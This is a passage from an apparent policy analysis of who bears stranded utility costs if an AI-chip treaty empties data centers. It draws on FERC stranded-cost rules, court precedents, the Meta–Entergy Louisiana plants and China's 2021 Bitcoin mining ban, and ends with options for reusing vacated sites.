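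Order No. 679, a 2006 rule meant to encourage transmission investment, allows full cost recovery when the owner abandons a project for reasons beyond its control. The owner must apply for this protection, which covers money spent after FERC grants it, and must later show that it spent the money prudently. If the protection doesn't apply, FERC normally splits the prudent costs evenly between customers and shareholders.

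Utilities have sought to recover the cost of replaced or canceled transmission projects before. FERC's June order cites a 2025 case in which it let Potomac Edison recover the cost of a local project that a regional one had replaced. In 2012, PJM canceled PATH, a planned line from West Virginia to Maryland, after PJM's demand forecasts fell. PATH's owners applied to recover about $121 million for the unbuilt line.

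A treaty would probably count as beyond the owner's control. An owner that kept signing construction contracts after the treaty looked likely to pass would have more trouble showing that it acted prudently. Regulators could reduce disputes over this by setting a date after which owners need permission to start new work on lines that mainly serve AI data centers.

Some customers pay for a line before it is finished. FERC can let an owner include construction work in progress in its rate base, so that the owner earns a return during construction. Microsoft argues that ATC has not justified this treatment in Wisconsin. If an owner earning this return cancels the line, an estimate of customers' losses should include both the return they have already paid and their share of the abandoned cost.

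Canceling a regional line also changes how its cost is divided. PJM provisionally divides the cost when it selects the project, then updates the division in the year the line is due to enter service. If the data centers have left by then, their zone's share may already have dropped, which would give the other zones a good reason to oppose finishing the line.

### Great Britain and Germany

A large customer on Great Britain's high-voltage grid pays for the equipment that only it can use, while all users share the cost of reinforcing the rest through yearly charges. The customer can pay for its own equipment over time, but if it leaves early, it must pay off the remaining value plus the cost of removal. For the $40 million substation, the remaining value would be $35 million after five years. Part of the yearly charge is a fixed amount per site, so a vacated site would keep paying that part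 until it disconnected. Other users would then cover its share, much as they do in a PJM zone.

Large customers in Germany pay more at the start. Besides paying for its own connection, a large customer usually pays a *Baukostenzuschuss*, a one-time contribution to the shared grid for each kilowatt it reserves. Transmission operators may charge less where the grid has room for new demand, which gives data centers a reason to build there. Grid operators have traditionally credited the money to all customers over 20 years.

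At an assumed €100 per kilowatt, the 100 MW site would have paid €10 million. After five years, €7.5 million of that would remain to lower other customers' charges, even if the operator had gone bankrupt. But €10 million is about a tenth of the cost of the upgrades in the Maryland example, so other customers would still bear most of the loss if nobody else needed the capacity.

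## Deciding who pays what remains: ratepayers, utility shareholders or taxpayers

The exit fee, the collateral and any resale may not cover all of the utility's investment. The largest remaining cost is often that of a power plant the utility built for the data center.

Suppose the utility serving the hypothetical 100 MW site built a 100 MW gas plant for $150 million and depreciates it evenly over 30 years. After five years, $125 million is still on the books. Suppose also that the plant can still sell 700,000 MWh a year, at a production cost of $31 per MWh. At $36 per MWh, the price assumed earlier for a market that many data centers have left, it earns $3.5 million a year. Those earnings over the remaining 25 years are worth $45 million at a 6% discount rate, so $80 million is stranded. At the earlier price of $45, the plant would be worth the full $125 million, with nothing stranded. The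 loss on this plant therefore comes from many sites leaving at once, not from the departure of its own customer.

About $66 million of the $159 million exit fee under Dominion's GS-5 tariff was for generation. Dividing the collateral in the same proportion gives these results:

| What the utility collects toward the plant | Left to divide |
|---|---|
| The exit fee: $66 million | $14 million |
| Only the collateral of a customer with weak credit: $40 million | $40 million |
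| Only the collateral of a customer with the best credit terms: $12 million | $68 million |
| Nothing, because the contract is older | $80 million |

The last row matters most for the next few years, because most sites vacated in that period would have older contracts. In that case, a factory taking over the substation on the terms assumed earlier would add another $15 million.

### Prudent when built, useless now

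A US regulator would ask whether the utility spent the $80 million prudently, given what it knew at the time, and whether the plant is still "used and useful" to customers. Building a gas plant for a customer with a signed contract would probably count as prudent, but the plant could stop being used and useful on the day the chips are removed.

The leading case on this conflict is the US Supreme Court's *Duquesne Light Co. v. Barasch* (1989). Duquesne and another Pennsylvania utility joined a venture in 1967 to build seven nuclear units. The partners canceled four of them in 1980, after Duquesne had spent about $35 million on those four. An administrative judge found its decisions "reasonable and prudent" at every stage, and the state commission let it recover the money over ten years. But a new state law barred utilities from charging customers for a plant until it was used and useful. Duquesne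 argued that the law took its property without compensation.

The Court sided with the state after looking at the overall effect on the company. The $35 million was only 1.9% of Duquesne's rate base, and losing it cut the company's annual allowance by 0.4%. An $80 million loss would be 8% of the rate base for the $1 billion utility in the earlier example, and a utility that lost several data centers could have a much stronger case. The Court also warned that a state would raise serious constitutional questions if it switched arbitrarily between methods so that investors paid for bad investments but did not benefit from good ones.

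The US Supreme Court's *Market Street Railway Co. v. Railroad Commission of California* (1945) concerned a failing streetcar company in San Francisco. California's regulator cut the company's fare from seven cents to six and allowed a return on only $7.95 million, the price the company had offered to accept from the city for its lines. The company valued its property at almost $42 million on its books. The Court upheld the order because the Constitution does not require a regulator to restore value that "economic forces" have destroyed. But it added that courts had used the due process clause to prevent "governmental destruction of existing economic values."

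A utility could quote that phrase after a treaty, since a government order would have emptied the site. The government could reply that its order covers the chips and still allows the power plant to operate. It could also cite *Charles River Bridge* (1837), which the utility lawyer Scott Hempling discusses in *From Streetcars to Solar Panels*. Massachusetts had authorized a second bridge beside an existing toll bridge. The new bridge soon became free to cross, which ruined the toll bridge's owners, and the Supreme Court awarded them no compensation.

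Hempling notes that no federal court has decided whether utilities have a constitutional right to recover stranded costs, except where the government made an explicit promise that amounts to a contract. A utility would therefore probably lose in court unless the state had promised recovery or the loss threatened its finances. A negotiator should read the order that approved each plant, because some states decide before construction starts that customers will pay for it.

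Regulators have a lot of freedom in deciding how much a utility can recover from ratepayers. They have allowed full recovery with a return, recovery of the cost alone, and no recovery. They can also treat an idle plant as useful for a time. Wisconsin's supreme court refused to exclude property just because it was not in service at the time. That ruling could help a utility with a vacated site that might house chips again within a few years.

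### The formula in Order No. 888

FERC faced a similar problem in 1996, when its Order No. 888 required utilities to carry other companies' power over their lines. Towns and cooperatives that had depended on one utility could now buy power elsewhere, leaving that utility with plants it had built for them. FERC let the utility bill a departing customer using a formula:

Stranded cost obligation = (expected yearly revenue − yearly market value of the released capacity and energy) × expected remaining years of service

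*The FERC, Stranded Cost Recovery, and Municipalization* (Basheda, Chodorow and colleagues, 1998) explains how to measure each term in FERC's stranded-cost formula. Expected revenue is normally the customer's average payment over the previous three years, minus the part for transmission. The market value is what the utility can get for the power it no longer has to supply to that customer. The remaining years are how long the utility could reasonably have expected to keep the customer. FERC calculates the result as a present value and caps it at what the customer would have contributed to fixed costs by staying.

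For the 100 MW site, suppose the operator paid $12.2 million a year toward the fixed cost of generation and $21.7 million for running the plant, or $33.9 million in all. The utility can now sell the power for $25.2 million, at $36 per MWh. With nine years left in the contract:

($33.9 million − $25.2 million) × 9 = $78 million, or $59 million in present value

The number of years has a large effect. An older contract with a one-year term would give only $8 million. If the regulator accepted the plant's remaining 25 years, the result would be $111 million. That is more than the $80 million stranded, because the site's payments had exceeded the cost of this plant. Many states avoided that problem by comparing a plant's book value with its market value.

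The market price matters almost as much. At $45 per MWh, the nine-year obligation falls from $59 million to $16 million. FERC chose to calculate the obligation only once because repeated recalculation would prolong disputes. After a treaty, nobody would know for some time how far prices would fall, so recalculating after two or three years might still be worthwhile. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Recovery of stranded costs by public utilities and transmitting utilities* also lets a customer who disputes the market value try to sell the power itself.

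The formula would need changes to fit a data center. It covers customers who switch suppliers but still use the utility's transmission lines, and the utility collects the money through that transmission service. An empty data center needs no transmission, so the utility would have to collect through the service contract or from collateral. State regulators would have to adopt the revised formula, because they set retail rates.

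FERC also said that Order No. 888 would not protect utilities from ordinary risks such as "industrial plant closure." A treaty closure is arguably different. FERC helped utilities because they could not have foreseen that FERC would change its rules, and the same reasoning could apply to a government order that removes chips. Under FERC's approach, a utility may seek recovery under a wholesale contract dated July 11, 1994, or earlier even if the contract has no exit fee, but a later contract must provide for recovery explicitly. A state that copied this approach could let a utility bill the operator of a site with an older contract and require utilities to write exit fees into new ones.

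### Five ways to pay for the plant

The table applies each option to the $80 million. It assumes a 7% allowed return and 5% interest on bonds, and ignores taxes. The totals are simple sums of yearly payments.

| Option | Customers pay in year one | Customers pay in total | Who bears the loss | Incentive for the utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full recovery in rates over 25 years | $8.8 million | $153 million | Customers | Little reason to insist on a long contract |
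| Partial disallowance: cost recovered over 10 years, with no return | $8.0 million | $80 million | Customers and shareholders | A reason to seek better contracts and resell quickly |
| Longer depreciation, over 40 years | $7.6 million | $195 million | Customers, many of them in the future | A reason to delay, since it keeps earning a return |
| Low-interest bonds over 25 years | $5.7 million | $142 million | Customers | No loss on past spending, but no further return either |
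| Public money | Nothing | Nothing | Taxpayers | Less reason to demand collateral |

Under partial disallowance, shareholders wait ten years for their money without earning anything on it, which costs them about $24 million in present value. A regulator could make them pay more by disallowing part of the $80 million as well. It could also let the utility keep a share of any sale price above $45 million, which would give the utility a reason to find a good buyer.

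Longer depreciation lowers the cost in the first year but costs the most overall. The gas plant would be 45 years old when customers finished paying for it, and it might have closed long before then.

With bonds, a state law creates a charge that customers can't avoid, and lenders accept a low interest rate because the charge makes repayment very likely. The utility receives its $80 million immediately. The saving is greater than the table shows, because customers also pay the income tax on a utility's profits. But the charge is hard to undo. If the chips came back after three years, customers would still owe 22 years of payments, so a regulator might wait to issue bonds until it knows whether the site will be used again.

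Public compensation should also be limited. A government could pay only for plants that regulators had approved before the treaty talks became public, and deduct exit fees and resale value from the amount. It should not cover lost future profits. As Hempling points out, a utility that gets its money back can invest it elsewhere, so paying for the profit as well would compensate it twice.

### Meta and Entergy Louisiana

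Louisiana has the same mismatch between contract length and plant life on a far larger scale. In August 2025, the state's regulator let the utility Entergy Louisiana build three gas plants to serve a Meta data center in Richland Parish. The plants total 2,262 MW and were originally estimated to cost $3.2 billion. The electricity contract lasts 15 years, with up to three extensions of five years each. Fifteen years is roughly half the average life of a gas turbine, according to News From The States' *Entergy Louisiana gains regulatory approval*.

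If Entergy depreciated its investment evenly over 30 years, $1.6 billion would still be on its books when the first term ended. Bloomberg's *Entergy, Energy Transfer Sign Gas Supply Agreement in Louisiana* (2025) reports that Entergy also has a pipeline contract, signed partly to support this project, that runs until January 2048. If Meta left in 2041, Entergy would have to keep paying for the pipeline for at least six more years.

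The contract's minimum charges are supposed to cover the yearly cost of the new plants during the first 15 years, and Entergy can also collect termination payments. The regulator's staff, Walmart and the Sierra Club supported Entergy Louisiana's *Joint Motion for Approval of Settlement Pursuant to Rule 57* (2025). BIZ Magazine reports that Entergy says the plants could replace its aging fleet after 2041. That is reasonable if Entergy would have had to build replacements anyway, but much less convincing if the chips leave in year five, when about $2.7 billion would remain and the older plants might still have years to run.

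The data center's ownership has since changed. An investment fund's joint venture now owns the company that signed the electricity contract, according to Miller (2026), *Motion for Investigation of the New Financial Arrangement of Meta Platforms, LLC*, a filing for two groups that opposed the project. Meta keeps a 20% stake and rents the site on four-year leases, so it could leave as early as 2033. Miller argues that the change may have undermined Meta's guarantee to Entergy, because Meta is no longer the customer's parent company.

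The customer owes Entergy for the full 15-year electricity contract even if Meta stops renting, so the filing overstates the problem when it treats the four-year lease as if it replaced that contract. But the filing also claims that the new parent has no assets besides the data center, which would make Meta's guarantee very important. Miller asked the regulator to obtain a legal opinion on who is bound and whether Entergy's claim ranks ahead of the investors'. A negotiator should want the same answers for any large site.

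Other customers also stand to lose the money Meta contributes to shared costs. Louisiana Economic Development's *Entergy Louisiana breaks ground on new state-of-the-art generation facilities* puts their savings from these contributions at $650 million over 15 years. If the savings are spread evenly, Meta's departure in year five could cost customers up to $430 million, in addition to the cost of any stranded plant. The exposure could also grow, as Shreveport-Bossier Journal's *Entergy Louisiana, Meta announce massive expansion agreement* (2026) describes plans for seven more gas plants, again at Meta's expense. However, MIRI's draft would probably let a campus this large keep its chips, and the campus might even become a receiving site.

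### The effect on a household bill

Higher fixed charges raise a household's bill, and cheaper wholesale power lowers it. The next example assumes that the utility sells 3 million MWh a year to its other customers, that each household uses 12 MWh, and that the utility recovers all $80 million through rates.

The gas plant then adds about $35 a year to a household's bill, and the substation adds $6. Transmission adds $1.50 if only the 100 MW site leaves, or $33 if the zone loses 2,000 MW, as in the earlier example. If wholesale power falls from $45 to $36 per MWh, a household saves up to $108 a year, depending on how much of its utility's power comes from the market.

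| Situation | Higher fixed charges | Cheaper power | Net change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site leaves and the market price stays at $45 | $7 | None | $7 more |
| Many sites leave; the utility lost one and buys a quarter of its power on the market | $74 | $27 | $47 more |
| Many sites leave; the utility lost none and buys all its power on the market | $33 | $108 | $75 less |

The first row leaves out the gas plant because the plant covers its costs at $45. The drop in price that saves households money also reduces the plant's value, so customers of a utility that owns such a plant lose part of their saving. Households whose utilities never served a vacated site gain the most.

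An exit fee on GS-5 terms would reduce the $47 increase to about $12. The increase also depends on the size of the utility. If it sold 60 million MWh a year, the plant and substation would add only about $2 to each household's bill, and the net increase would be $8. The 20% fall in prices may be an overestimate. If so, the savings and the loss on the plant would both be smaller.

Evidence from the arrival of data centers is only a rough guide to what would happen if they left. Beer, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates*, reviewed 11 studies for the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, and found no evidence that other customers had subsidized data centers. One of the studies estimated that the average Amazon site it examined paid $3.4 million more than it cost to serve, so losing such a customer would raise other bills slightly. But Beer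 and colleagues attribute about half of an earlier jump in PJM's capacity price to load growth, mainly from data centers. Consolidation might reverse that part of the increase.

### Who should pay?

One argument for charging ratepayers is that the utility had a duty to serve the data center, a regulator approved the plant, and customers would have shared the benefit if the site had stayed. Investors who expect states to break such commitments will charge more to finance the next plant. Basheda and colleagues, who worked for a utility, trace this argument to Alexander Hamilton's defense of repaying the national debt in 1790. But households did not choose the data center and usually can't switch utilities. Protecting such captive customers was one of FERC's main reasons for billing the departing customer.

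Shareholders receive a return partly because they take risks. The utility's managers also negotiated the contract, and they could have asked for a longer term or more collateral. But regulation limits what shareholders can gain. They earn roughly the same return however profitable the data center becomes, and a regulator that makes them bear the risk of a treaty should have allowed for it in that return. This objection to charging shareholders is stronger for a plant approved in 2022 than for one approved after governments begin negotiating a treaty, when the utility can ask for a treaty clause.

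If the agreement makes everyone safer, there is a stronger case for charging taxpayers than ratepayers or shareholders. There is no good reason for households near a vacated site to pay more for that safety than households elsewhere, and income taxes usually take less from poor families than a charge on electricity does. But public money could end up rescuing companies that can afford to pay, and utilities that expect a rescue will have less reason to protect their other customers.

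That objection is serious, but it mostly concerns who pays first. The operator and its guarantors should pay first, up to the limit of the contract. For plants approved before the talks, the government could then repay the utility the remaining cost over ten years, without a return on its investment. For the $80 million, taxpayers would pay $8 million a year, shareholders would bear the $24 million cost of waiting, and households would pay nothing toward the plant. For plants approved later, shareholders should bear more of the loss, because the utility had a chance to cover the risk in the contract.

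## Checking the estimates against computing sites that were emptied before

The estimates for the 100 MW site depend on guesses about how long it would stand empty, who would buy its electricity and how far prices would fall. The closest precedent is from 2021, when the Chinese government shut down nearly half of the world's Bitcoin mining. Bitcoin miners run warehouses full of specialized computers that compete to solve mathematical puzzles for new units of the digital currency. Electricity is a major cost, so miners set up where it is cheap and plentiful.

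Two less close comparisons help with questions we can't answer from China's ban. In rural Washington State, some miners left or went bankrupt after local utilities raised their prices. In China, many AI data centers built since 2023 have had few customers.

| | What remained | Who bore the loss | How long it stood empty | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mines in China, 2021 | Warehouses, fans and power supply deals | Mine owners; coal plants lost sales | Under six months for some; unknown for most | Other users took the power, and some miners came back illegally |
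| Bitcoin mines in central Washington, from 2018 | Mining halls and their grid connections | Owners and their creditors, including a utility | More than a year at one company's site | Other miners, then growing local demand for power |
| AI data centers in China, from 2023 | Complete sites, with their chips | Local governments and private investors | Never fully empty, but little used for about two years | A government plan to pool and sell the spare computing |

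### The 2021 shutdown

A committee of China's State Council, the national cabinet, announced a crackdown on cryptocurrency mining on May 21, 2021. *The Challenge of Regulating Dirty New Industries* (George, Han and Salvo, 2026) lists the provincial orders that followed: Inner Mongolia on May 25, Xinjiang on June 9, Yunnan on June 12 and Sichuan on June 18. These four provinces hosted about 90% of the country's mining.

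Barrett's *China is rationing hydropower—and Bitcoin mines are getting cut off* (2021) reports that Sichuan ordered power companies to shut down 26 suspected mines by June 20. Hong Kong Free Press' *Bitcoin dives as China widens crackdown on crypto mining* (2021) cites Chinese media reports that the shutdown went further, with every mine in the province losing power at midnight that Sunday. Miners therefore had about two days, compared with 120 days in MIRI's draft treaty.

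Feng and Borak report in *Bitcoin dreams dry up in China* that officials had previously praised nine of the 26 as model enterprises for using surplus hydropower. A lender or utility should not assume that a site the government has welcomed will be allowed to stay.

Caixin's *The Fall of China’s Last Bitcoin Mining Haven* (2021) describes one of the 26. It had 80,000 machines, 2,000 large fans and 80 employees, and its owner had negotiated a deal with a state-owned hydropower plant. It could earn more than 90 million yuan ($14 million) in the six wettest months of the year. It closed on June 19 after operating for about a year and a half, and two days later villagers were loading the machines onto a truck. The owner, who had more than ten such mines in Sichuan, sent employees to look for sites in North America and Kazakhstan and bought an oilfield in Canada. The manager, who had mortgaged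 his apartment to enter the business, planned to start again on a smaller scale with old equipment. Caixin mentions no compensation for either man and no new tenant for the building.

Miners in China did shut down, at least at first. Caixin reports that global mining power fell 48% between May 13 and June 21, close to China's 46% share in April. University of Cambridge data show no mining in China in July and August, although some miners may have been hiding their location.

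### Where the machines and the electricity went

Most of the machines that left China seem to have gone to the United States. George and colleagues used customs records to compare trade in mining equipment with trade in similar electronics. After the ban, China's exports of mining equipment to countries with established mining industries grew 30% relative to exports of the similar electronics, mainly because of shipments to the United States. American imports peaked several months after the ban, so many machines probably spent time in storage. Most of the machines sent to the United States went to states that already had large mines, such as Texas and Georgia.

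To measure the effect on electricity, George and colleagues used monthly data for each Chinese province from January 2018 to July 2023. They compared the four mining provinces with the rest of the country:

Effect of the ban = change in mining provinces − change in other provinces

This method, called difference-in-differences, removes anything that affected all provinces equally, such as a national recession. The study also adjusts for weather and for each province's own trend, and the results still hold when it accounts for COVID-19 lockdowns.

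Electricity use fell by 1,170 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a month in each mining province, or about 5%. The total fall of 4,679 GWh a month equals the use of about 80 sites like the hypothetical one. In the five main American mining states, electricity use rose by about 2,100 GWh a month. The study's combined estimate is that the American increase offset 31% of the fall in China. Consolidation would offset a far larger share of the fall in electricity use, since most of the chips would keep running.

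Losing the miners seems to have done hydropower plants little harm. George and colleagues found no fall in hydropower output, while output from coal and other fossil-fuel plants fell by 953 GWh a month in each mining province. The provinces also sent 14% more electricity to the rest of China. Two very large dams that opened in the region in June 2021 account for part of that increase, but exports also rose from Inner Mongolia, which had no new dam.

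Other buyers already wanted the power. Barrett reports that demand in Yunnan had risen 30% that year and that the province had eight aluminum smelters, up from three in 2019. One of Sichuan's dams had spare capacity on its line to Shanghai. The miners left during a shortage, so the power system lost little. An agreement that emptied many AI data centers might create a surplus. Province-wide figures could also hide losses at a small dam whose only large customer was one of these miners.

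The ban can't show whether power prices would fall 20%, as assumed earlier for the hypothetical site, because Chinese provinces fixed their electricity prices and rarely changed them.

Nobody appears to have measured how much tax revenue local governments lost. Satellite images of nighttime lights, a rough measure of economic activity, show no relative decline in the mining provinces. But a province is much too large an area to reveal what happened to a remote county that lost its biggest business.

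### The miners who came back

Mining resumed in China within months, and by December 2021 the country had 21% of the world's Bitcoin mining, according to Cambridge data reported in Fortune's *China Bitcoin mining surge despite ban* (2022). Some of that mining may never have stopped, and may have reappeared in the data because miners became less careful about hiding their location. George and colleagues found no drop in Sichuan's electricity use after the ban, and suggest that miners there may have bought power from small dams not connected to the main grid.

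One explanation for Bitcoin mining's return to China is that the country had too much electricity and too many data centers. Channels Television's *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds* (2025) reports this, based on Reuters reporting from November 2025. Reuters attributes the explanation to one unnamed person at a company that makes mining machines, who said cash-strapped local governments had invested too much in data centers.

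The rebound is well supported. Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) put China's share at 14.1% late that year, using data from mining pools (groups of miners who share their earnings), machine sales and software. The evidence that underused data centers contributed to the rebound is much weaker. Miners had returned in large numbers by the end of 2021, two years before the boom in AI data centers. An underused data center could have offered miners its building and power, but its AI chips couldn't have mined Bitcoin profitably, because that requires machines designed only for mining. Cheap electricity is a more plausible cause, and a former miner in Sichuan told Reuters that people who could get it were still mining.

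The government has since tightened enforcement, though reports of the results vary widely. *China BTC miners shut down roughly 1.3 GW in Xinjiang* (Harper, 2025) reported in December 2025 that inspections had taken as much as 100 exahashes per second offline (an exahash is a quintillion guesses at a puzzle). *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (TheEnergyMag, 2025) checked that claim against data from individual mining pools. A cold snap had forced American miners to switch off the same weekend, and only about 20 exahashes per second of the drop looked like a lasting loss in Xinjiang.

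*Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) puts China's mining in mid-2026 at about 115 exahashes per second, or 12.2% of the world total. China's mining had fallen by a fifth since late 2025, while mining worldwide fell by about 9%. At the ratio of power to computing in Harper's report, China's remaining miners use about 1.5 GW, or more if their machines are old. Five years after a national ban, miners in China probably still draw at least a fifth as much power as the ban removed, which is a warning for anyone who has to check that vacated sites stay empty.

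### China's underused AI data centers

China did overbuild data centers, though this probably didn't cause the return of mining. MIT Technology Review reported that local governments and companies there announced more than 500 data-center projects in 2023 and 2024. In March 2025 it cited Chinese media reports that up to 80% of the new computing capacity was unused. In July 2025 Reuters reported that utilization was typically 20% to 30%.

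Many of these sites were in remote areas with cheap power. That suited training AI models, which doesn't need a fast connection to users, but demand was shifting toward running finished models, which works better near big cities. Some of the developers also had no experience with data centers. The monthly rent for a server with eight H100 chips fell from a peak of about 180,000 yuan to 75,000. Owners, including local governments that had invested public money, bore that loss.

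In response, the government set out to connect the sites in a national network and sell their spare computing, with common technical standards due by 2028. Reuters still mentioned the glut in November 2025, though growing demand for AI may have reduced it since.

A vacated site would have the same location problem but could not use the same solution, because it would have no computing to sell. The Chinese sites also lost money because they had too few customers, whereas a treaty would empty sites whose customers were still paying. The main lesson from the Chinese sites is that a modern building with plenty of power can be short of business for two years, even with the chips still inside.

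### Central Washington's miners

Dams on the Columbia River give central Washington some of the cheapest electricity in the United States, and Bitcoin miners rushed there when the currency's price soared in 2017. Steve Wright, a former head of Chelan County's utility, told Congress that residents worried about how easily the miners could leave (KNKX, 2022).

The utilities in Chelan, Douglas and Grant counties in Washington raised electricity prices for crypto miners because the miners used a lot of power and investing in equipment for them was risky. Some miners then left and others went bankrupt, according to InvestigateWest's *Investors make a massive bet on crypto mining*. Many startups chose Texas instead, where regulation was lighter, according to The Chronicle's *The thrill is gone for Central Washington's once-hot crypto industry*.

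Grant County's utility voted to roughly triple miners' rates over three years, and miners sued in 2019 (Banse, *Cryptocurrency miners go to federal court to block 'crippling' electric rate hike*). A federal judge refused to block the increase. The county's 13 remaining mines use only 27 MW, a fraction of the power requested from the utility since 2017 (InvestigateWest, *Why PNW officials are only now deciding how to regulate crypto mining*). If the utility had built for every request, it might have been left with unsold capacity, like AEP's 750 MW.

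The utility in Douglas County lost money on Giga Watt, a cryptocurrency-mining company with halls there, which filed for bankruptcy in November 2018 owing the utility about $310,000 for electricity. It shut down early in 2019, and in May 2020 another company bought its rights to a mining site in the state and started mining again. The unpaid bill was small because it covered power already used. A utility that had also built a $40 million substation for one bankrupt customer would have had far more to recover.

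Power has since become scarcer in the county. KPQ's *Douglas PUD Proposal Would Cut Off Electricity To Bitcoin Miners* reports that 26 miners and two data centers now use as much electricity as all the county's residents, and that the utility has proposed cutting off the miners that use the most in 2028. The utility expects other customers to need the output of its dam, and buying clean power on the market would cost more. A utility that is short of power would gain when a large customer leaves, so a negotiator should check whether local supply is short before assuming that a closure will raise bills.

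### What miners did to local bills and wages

*When cryptomining comes to town* (Benetton, Compiani and Morse, 2023) estimated how much miners cost their neighbors in Upstate New York. Because electricity prices rise for many reasons, the study used changes in the price of Bitcoin to isolate the miners' effect. These changes affect how much power miners want but should not directly affect how much households use. The study combined them with monthly data on electricity use and prices in each town, and used local news reports to find the mines.

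The average household paid an extra $88 a year because of the miners, and the average small business paid an extra $168. Households and small businesses together paid $296 million more, while local governments in mining towns collected almost $40 million in extra revenue. Power companies also gained at least $62 million in profit, by the study's estimate. Two of the study's three economists had funding from a research program run by Ripple, a company whose digital currency doesn't depend on mining.

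If household electricity bills fall when miners leave by about as much as they rose when miners arrived, a household would save about $88. That is within the $27 to $108 that a household saved on cheaper power in the earlier example. But Benetton and colleagues measured the effect of miners arriving in a region with existing hydropower, so their estimate doesn't include the fixed cost of new power plants, which could cancel the saving near a vacated AI site.

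The town that hosted the site could also lose more than its neighbors, because savings on electricity spread across a region while local taxes do not. Some American counties tax computers as well as buildings, so removing the computers could eliminate most of a site's tax base there.

The same study covers 218 inland Chinese cities, 52 of which had signs of mining. Electricity prices there were fixed, so extra demand led to rationing instead of higher bills. After miners arrived, yearly investment in buildings and equipment fell by 19% relative to similar cities, and wages fell by 10%. Benetton and colleagues adjusted for the features that attract miners, such as cold weather and nearby power plants, but the effects are large, and mining cities may have differed in other ways. If the results are right, factories could benefit when computers leave a place that is short of electricity.

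### Why an AI site would lose more

A mining hall is much cheaper than an AI data center. Caixin mentions a $26 million deal by the Chinese company Bit Mining to build a 57 MW mining center in Texas, which works out to about $450,000 per MW. At that price, a 100 MW mining hall would cost about $45 million, compared with $970 million for the land, buildings and plant of the hypothetical AI site. Mines like the one in Sichuan mostly need a roof, fans and a power supply, whereas an AI site also needs liquid cooling.

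Mine owners also recover their money faster. The owner of the Sichuan mine, who hosted other people's machines for a fee, told Caixin that he could generally break even in a year. The landlord of the hypothetical AI site would need almost eight years to recover its spending from rent of $126 million a year. After five years, the mine owner would have made several times his investment, while the landlord would still have about a third of its spending to recover.

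Bitcoin miners in China also regularly left halls empty. *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) shows that Sichuan's share of the country's mining rose from 15% to 61% during the 2020 rainy season, while Xinjiang's fell from 55% to 10%. Miners trucked their machines to wherever power was cheapest, so a long electricity contract at one site would have made little sense for many of them. The AI site, by contrast, has ten years left on its power purchase agreement.

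Because of these differences, vacating an AI site would probably cost more than the shutdown in China suggests, even though the chips' owners would lose less than the miners did. AI chips would have a receiving site and can do many kinds of work, whereas Bitcoin machines that couldn't leave China had almost no other legal use.

None of these cases confirms the two-year sale period used in the earlier break-up example. If the sale took five years at the same prices, the stranded cost of the buildings and plant would rise from $608 million to about $664 million. Finding a buyer for the whole site would matter much more than selling the parts quickly.

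## Finding a new use for the site

Breaking up the 100 MW site and selling the parts would bring in about $137 million in today's money, after two years of upkeep. A new use is worth having if its expected income exceeds the cost of converting the site, running it and paying any remaining grid charges:

Value of a new use = (yearly income − operating cost − grid charges) × 7.36 − conversion cost

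As before, multiplying by 7.36 converts ten yearly payments to present value. The $970 million construction cost is sunk, so it doesn't appear in the calculation.

On terms like those of Dominion's GS-5 tariff, the owner would owe $17.7 million a year in grid charges even if the site stood empty, and $24.4 million if a tenant drew the full 100 MW. Only the extra $6.7 million should then affect the owner's decision. The examples below assume an older contract with no minimum, under which the whole charge would affect the decision.

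### What an AI building offers another tenant

If each rack drew 125 kW, the site's 80 MW of computers filled only 640 racks. Ordinary servers need much less power. The *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) found that the most common rack at a data center draws about 11 kW on average, or 7.8 kW without the few sites that specialize in very dense racks. A survey by the trade group AFCOM, cited in Upsite's *What is Going on with Rack Density?*, found an average of 27 kW. At 11 to 27 kW each, 640 racks would use only 7 to 17 MW.

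The owner could fit in more racks, but an AI building has little floor space relative to its power supply. Loizeau (2026), in *Building AI data centres at half the cost*, reports that specialist AI cloud companies spend about half as much per megawatt as builders of conventional cloud sites, most obviously because their buildings are smaller. Building small saves money at first but limits how many racks the owner can add after the chips are removed.

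Most ordinary servers have no cold plates, so the liquid loops would have nothing to cool. The owner could keep the cooling towers and large pipes and connect them to fan units, or to water-cooled doors that take heat from the air behind each rack. The water would have to be colder, though, because cold plates can work with water at 40°C, while ordinary servers generally need air below about 27°C. A site in a warm climate might therefore need more chillers.

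Floors are less of a problem. AI racks are heavy, as REBusinessOnline notes, so a floor built for them can carry ordinary servers. Many older corporate data centers have floors too weak and ceilings too low for modern equipment, according to Bisnow's *Aging Corporate Data Centers Are Tough To Redevelop*. Bisnow also reports that a building designed for one user often has a single power and cooling system, while tenants sharing a building expect separate ones. AI sites may have the same problem.

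Some AI sites have less backup power than a bank would accept, because a training run can restart from a saved copy after a power cut.

A site can't be moved closer to its users or to other data centers. Light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km through optical fiber, so a user that far away waits at least 10 milliseconds for a reply. That delay hardly matters for an overnight calculation. But cloud companies often keep synchronized copies of data in several buildings, which usually have to be within a few tens of kilometers of each other.

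Nobody appears to have published the cost of converting an AI data center, so most of these figures are assumptions:

| Mismatch | Change needed for ordinary servers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rack density | New racks and power distribution | $1 million per MW (assumed) |
| Liquid cooling | Fan units or water-cooled doors, and colder water | $2 million per MW (assumed) |
| Floor loading | Usually none | Nothing |
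| Backup power | Generators and batteries, if the site lacks them | Up to $3.5 million per MW, at Bernstein's prices |
| Network delay | A new fiber route adds reliability but little speed | Depends on the distance to the nearest network |

### Five possible uses

Apart from permitted AI work under inspection, the owner has five main candidates:

| Use | Power density | Cooling | Can the site be remote? | Likely demand |
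|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing and storage | About 8 to 27 kW per rack | Mostly air | Only for backups and other work that can wait | Large, but mostly near cities |
| Scientific computing on general-purpose processors | Often above 50 kW per rack | Often liquid | Yes | A small number of large machines |
| Cryptocurrency mining | A few kW per machine, closely packed | Mostly fans | Yes | Income per machine falls as miners add machines |
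| Manufacturing | Low, except in smelters and similar plants | Depends on the process | Yes, with roads and workers nearby | Local |
| Batteries | Up to the full 100 MW, outdoors | Built into the battery units | Yes, if the grid there needs storage | Already crowded in some markets |

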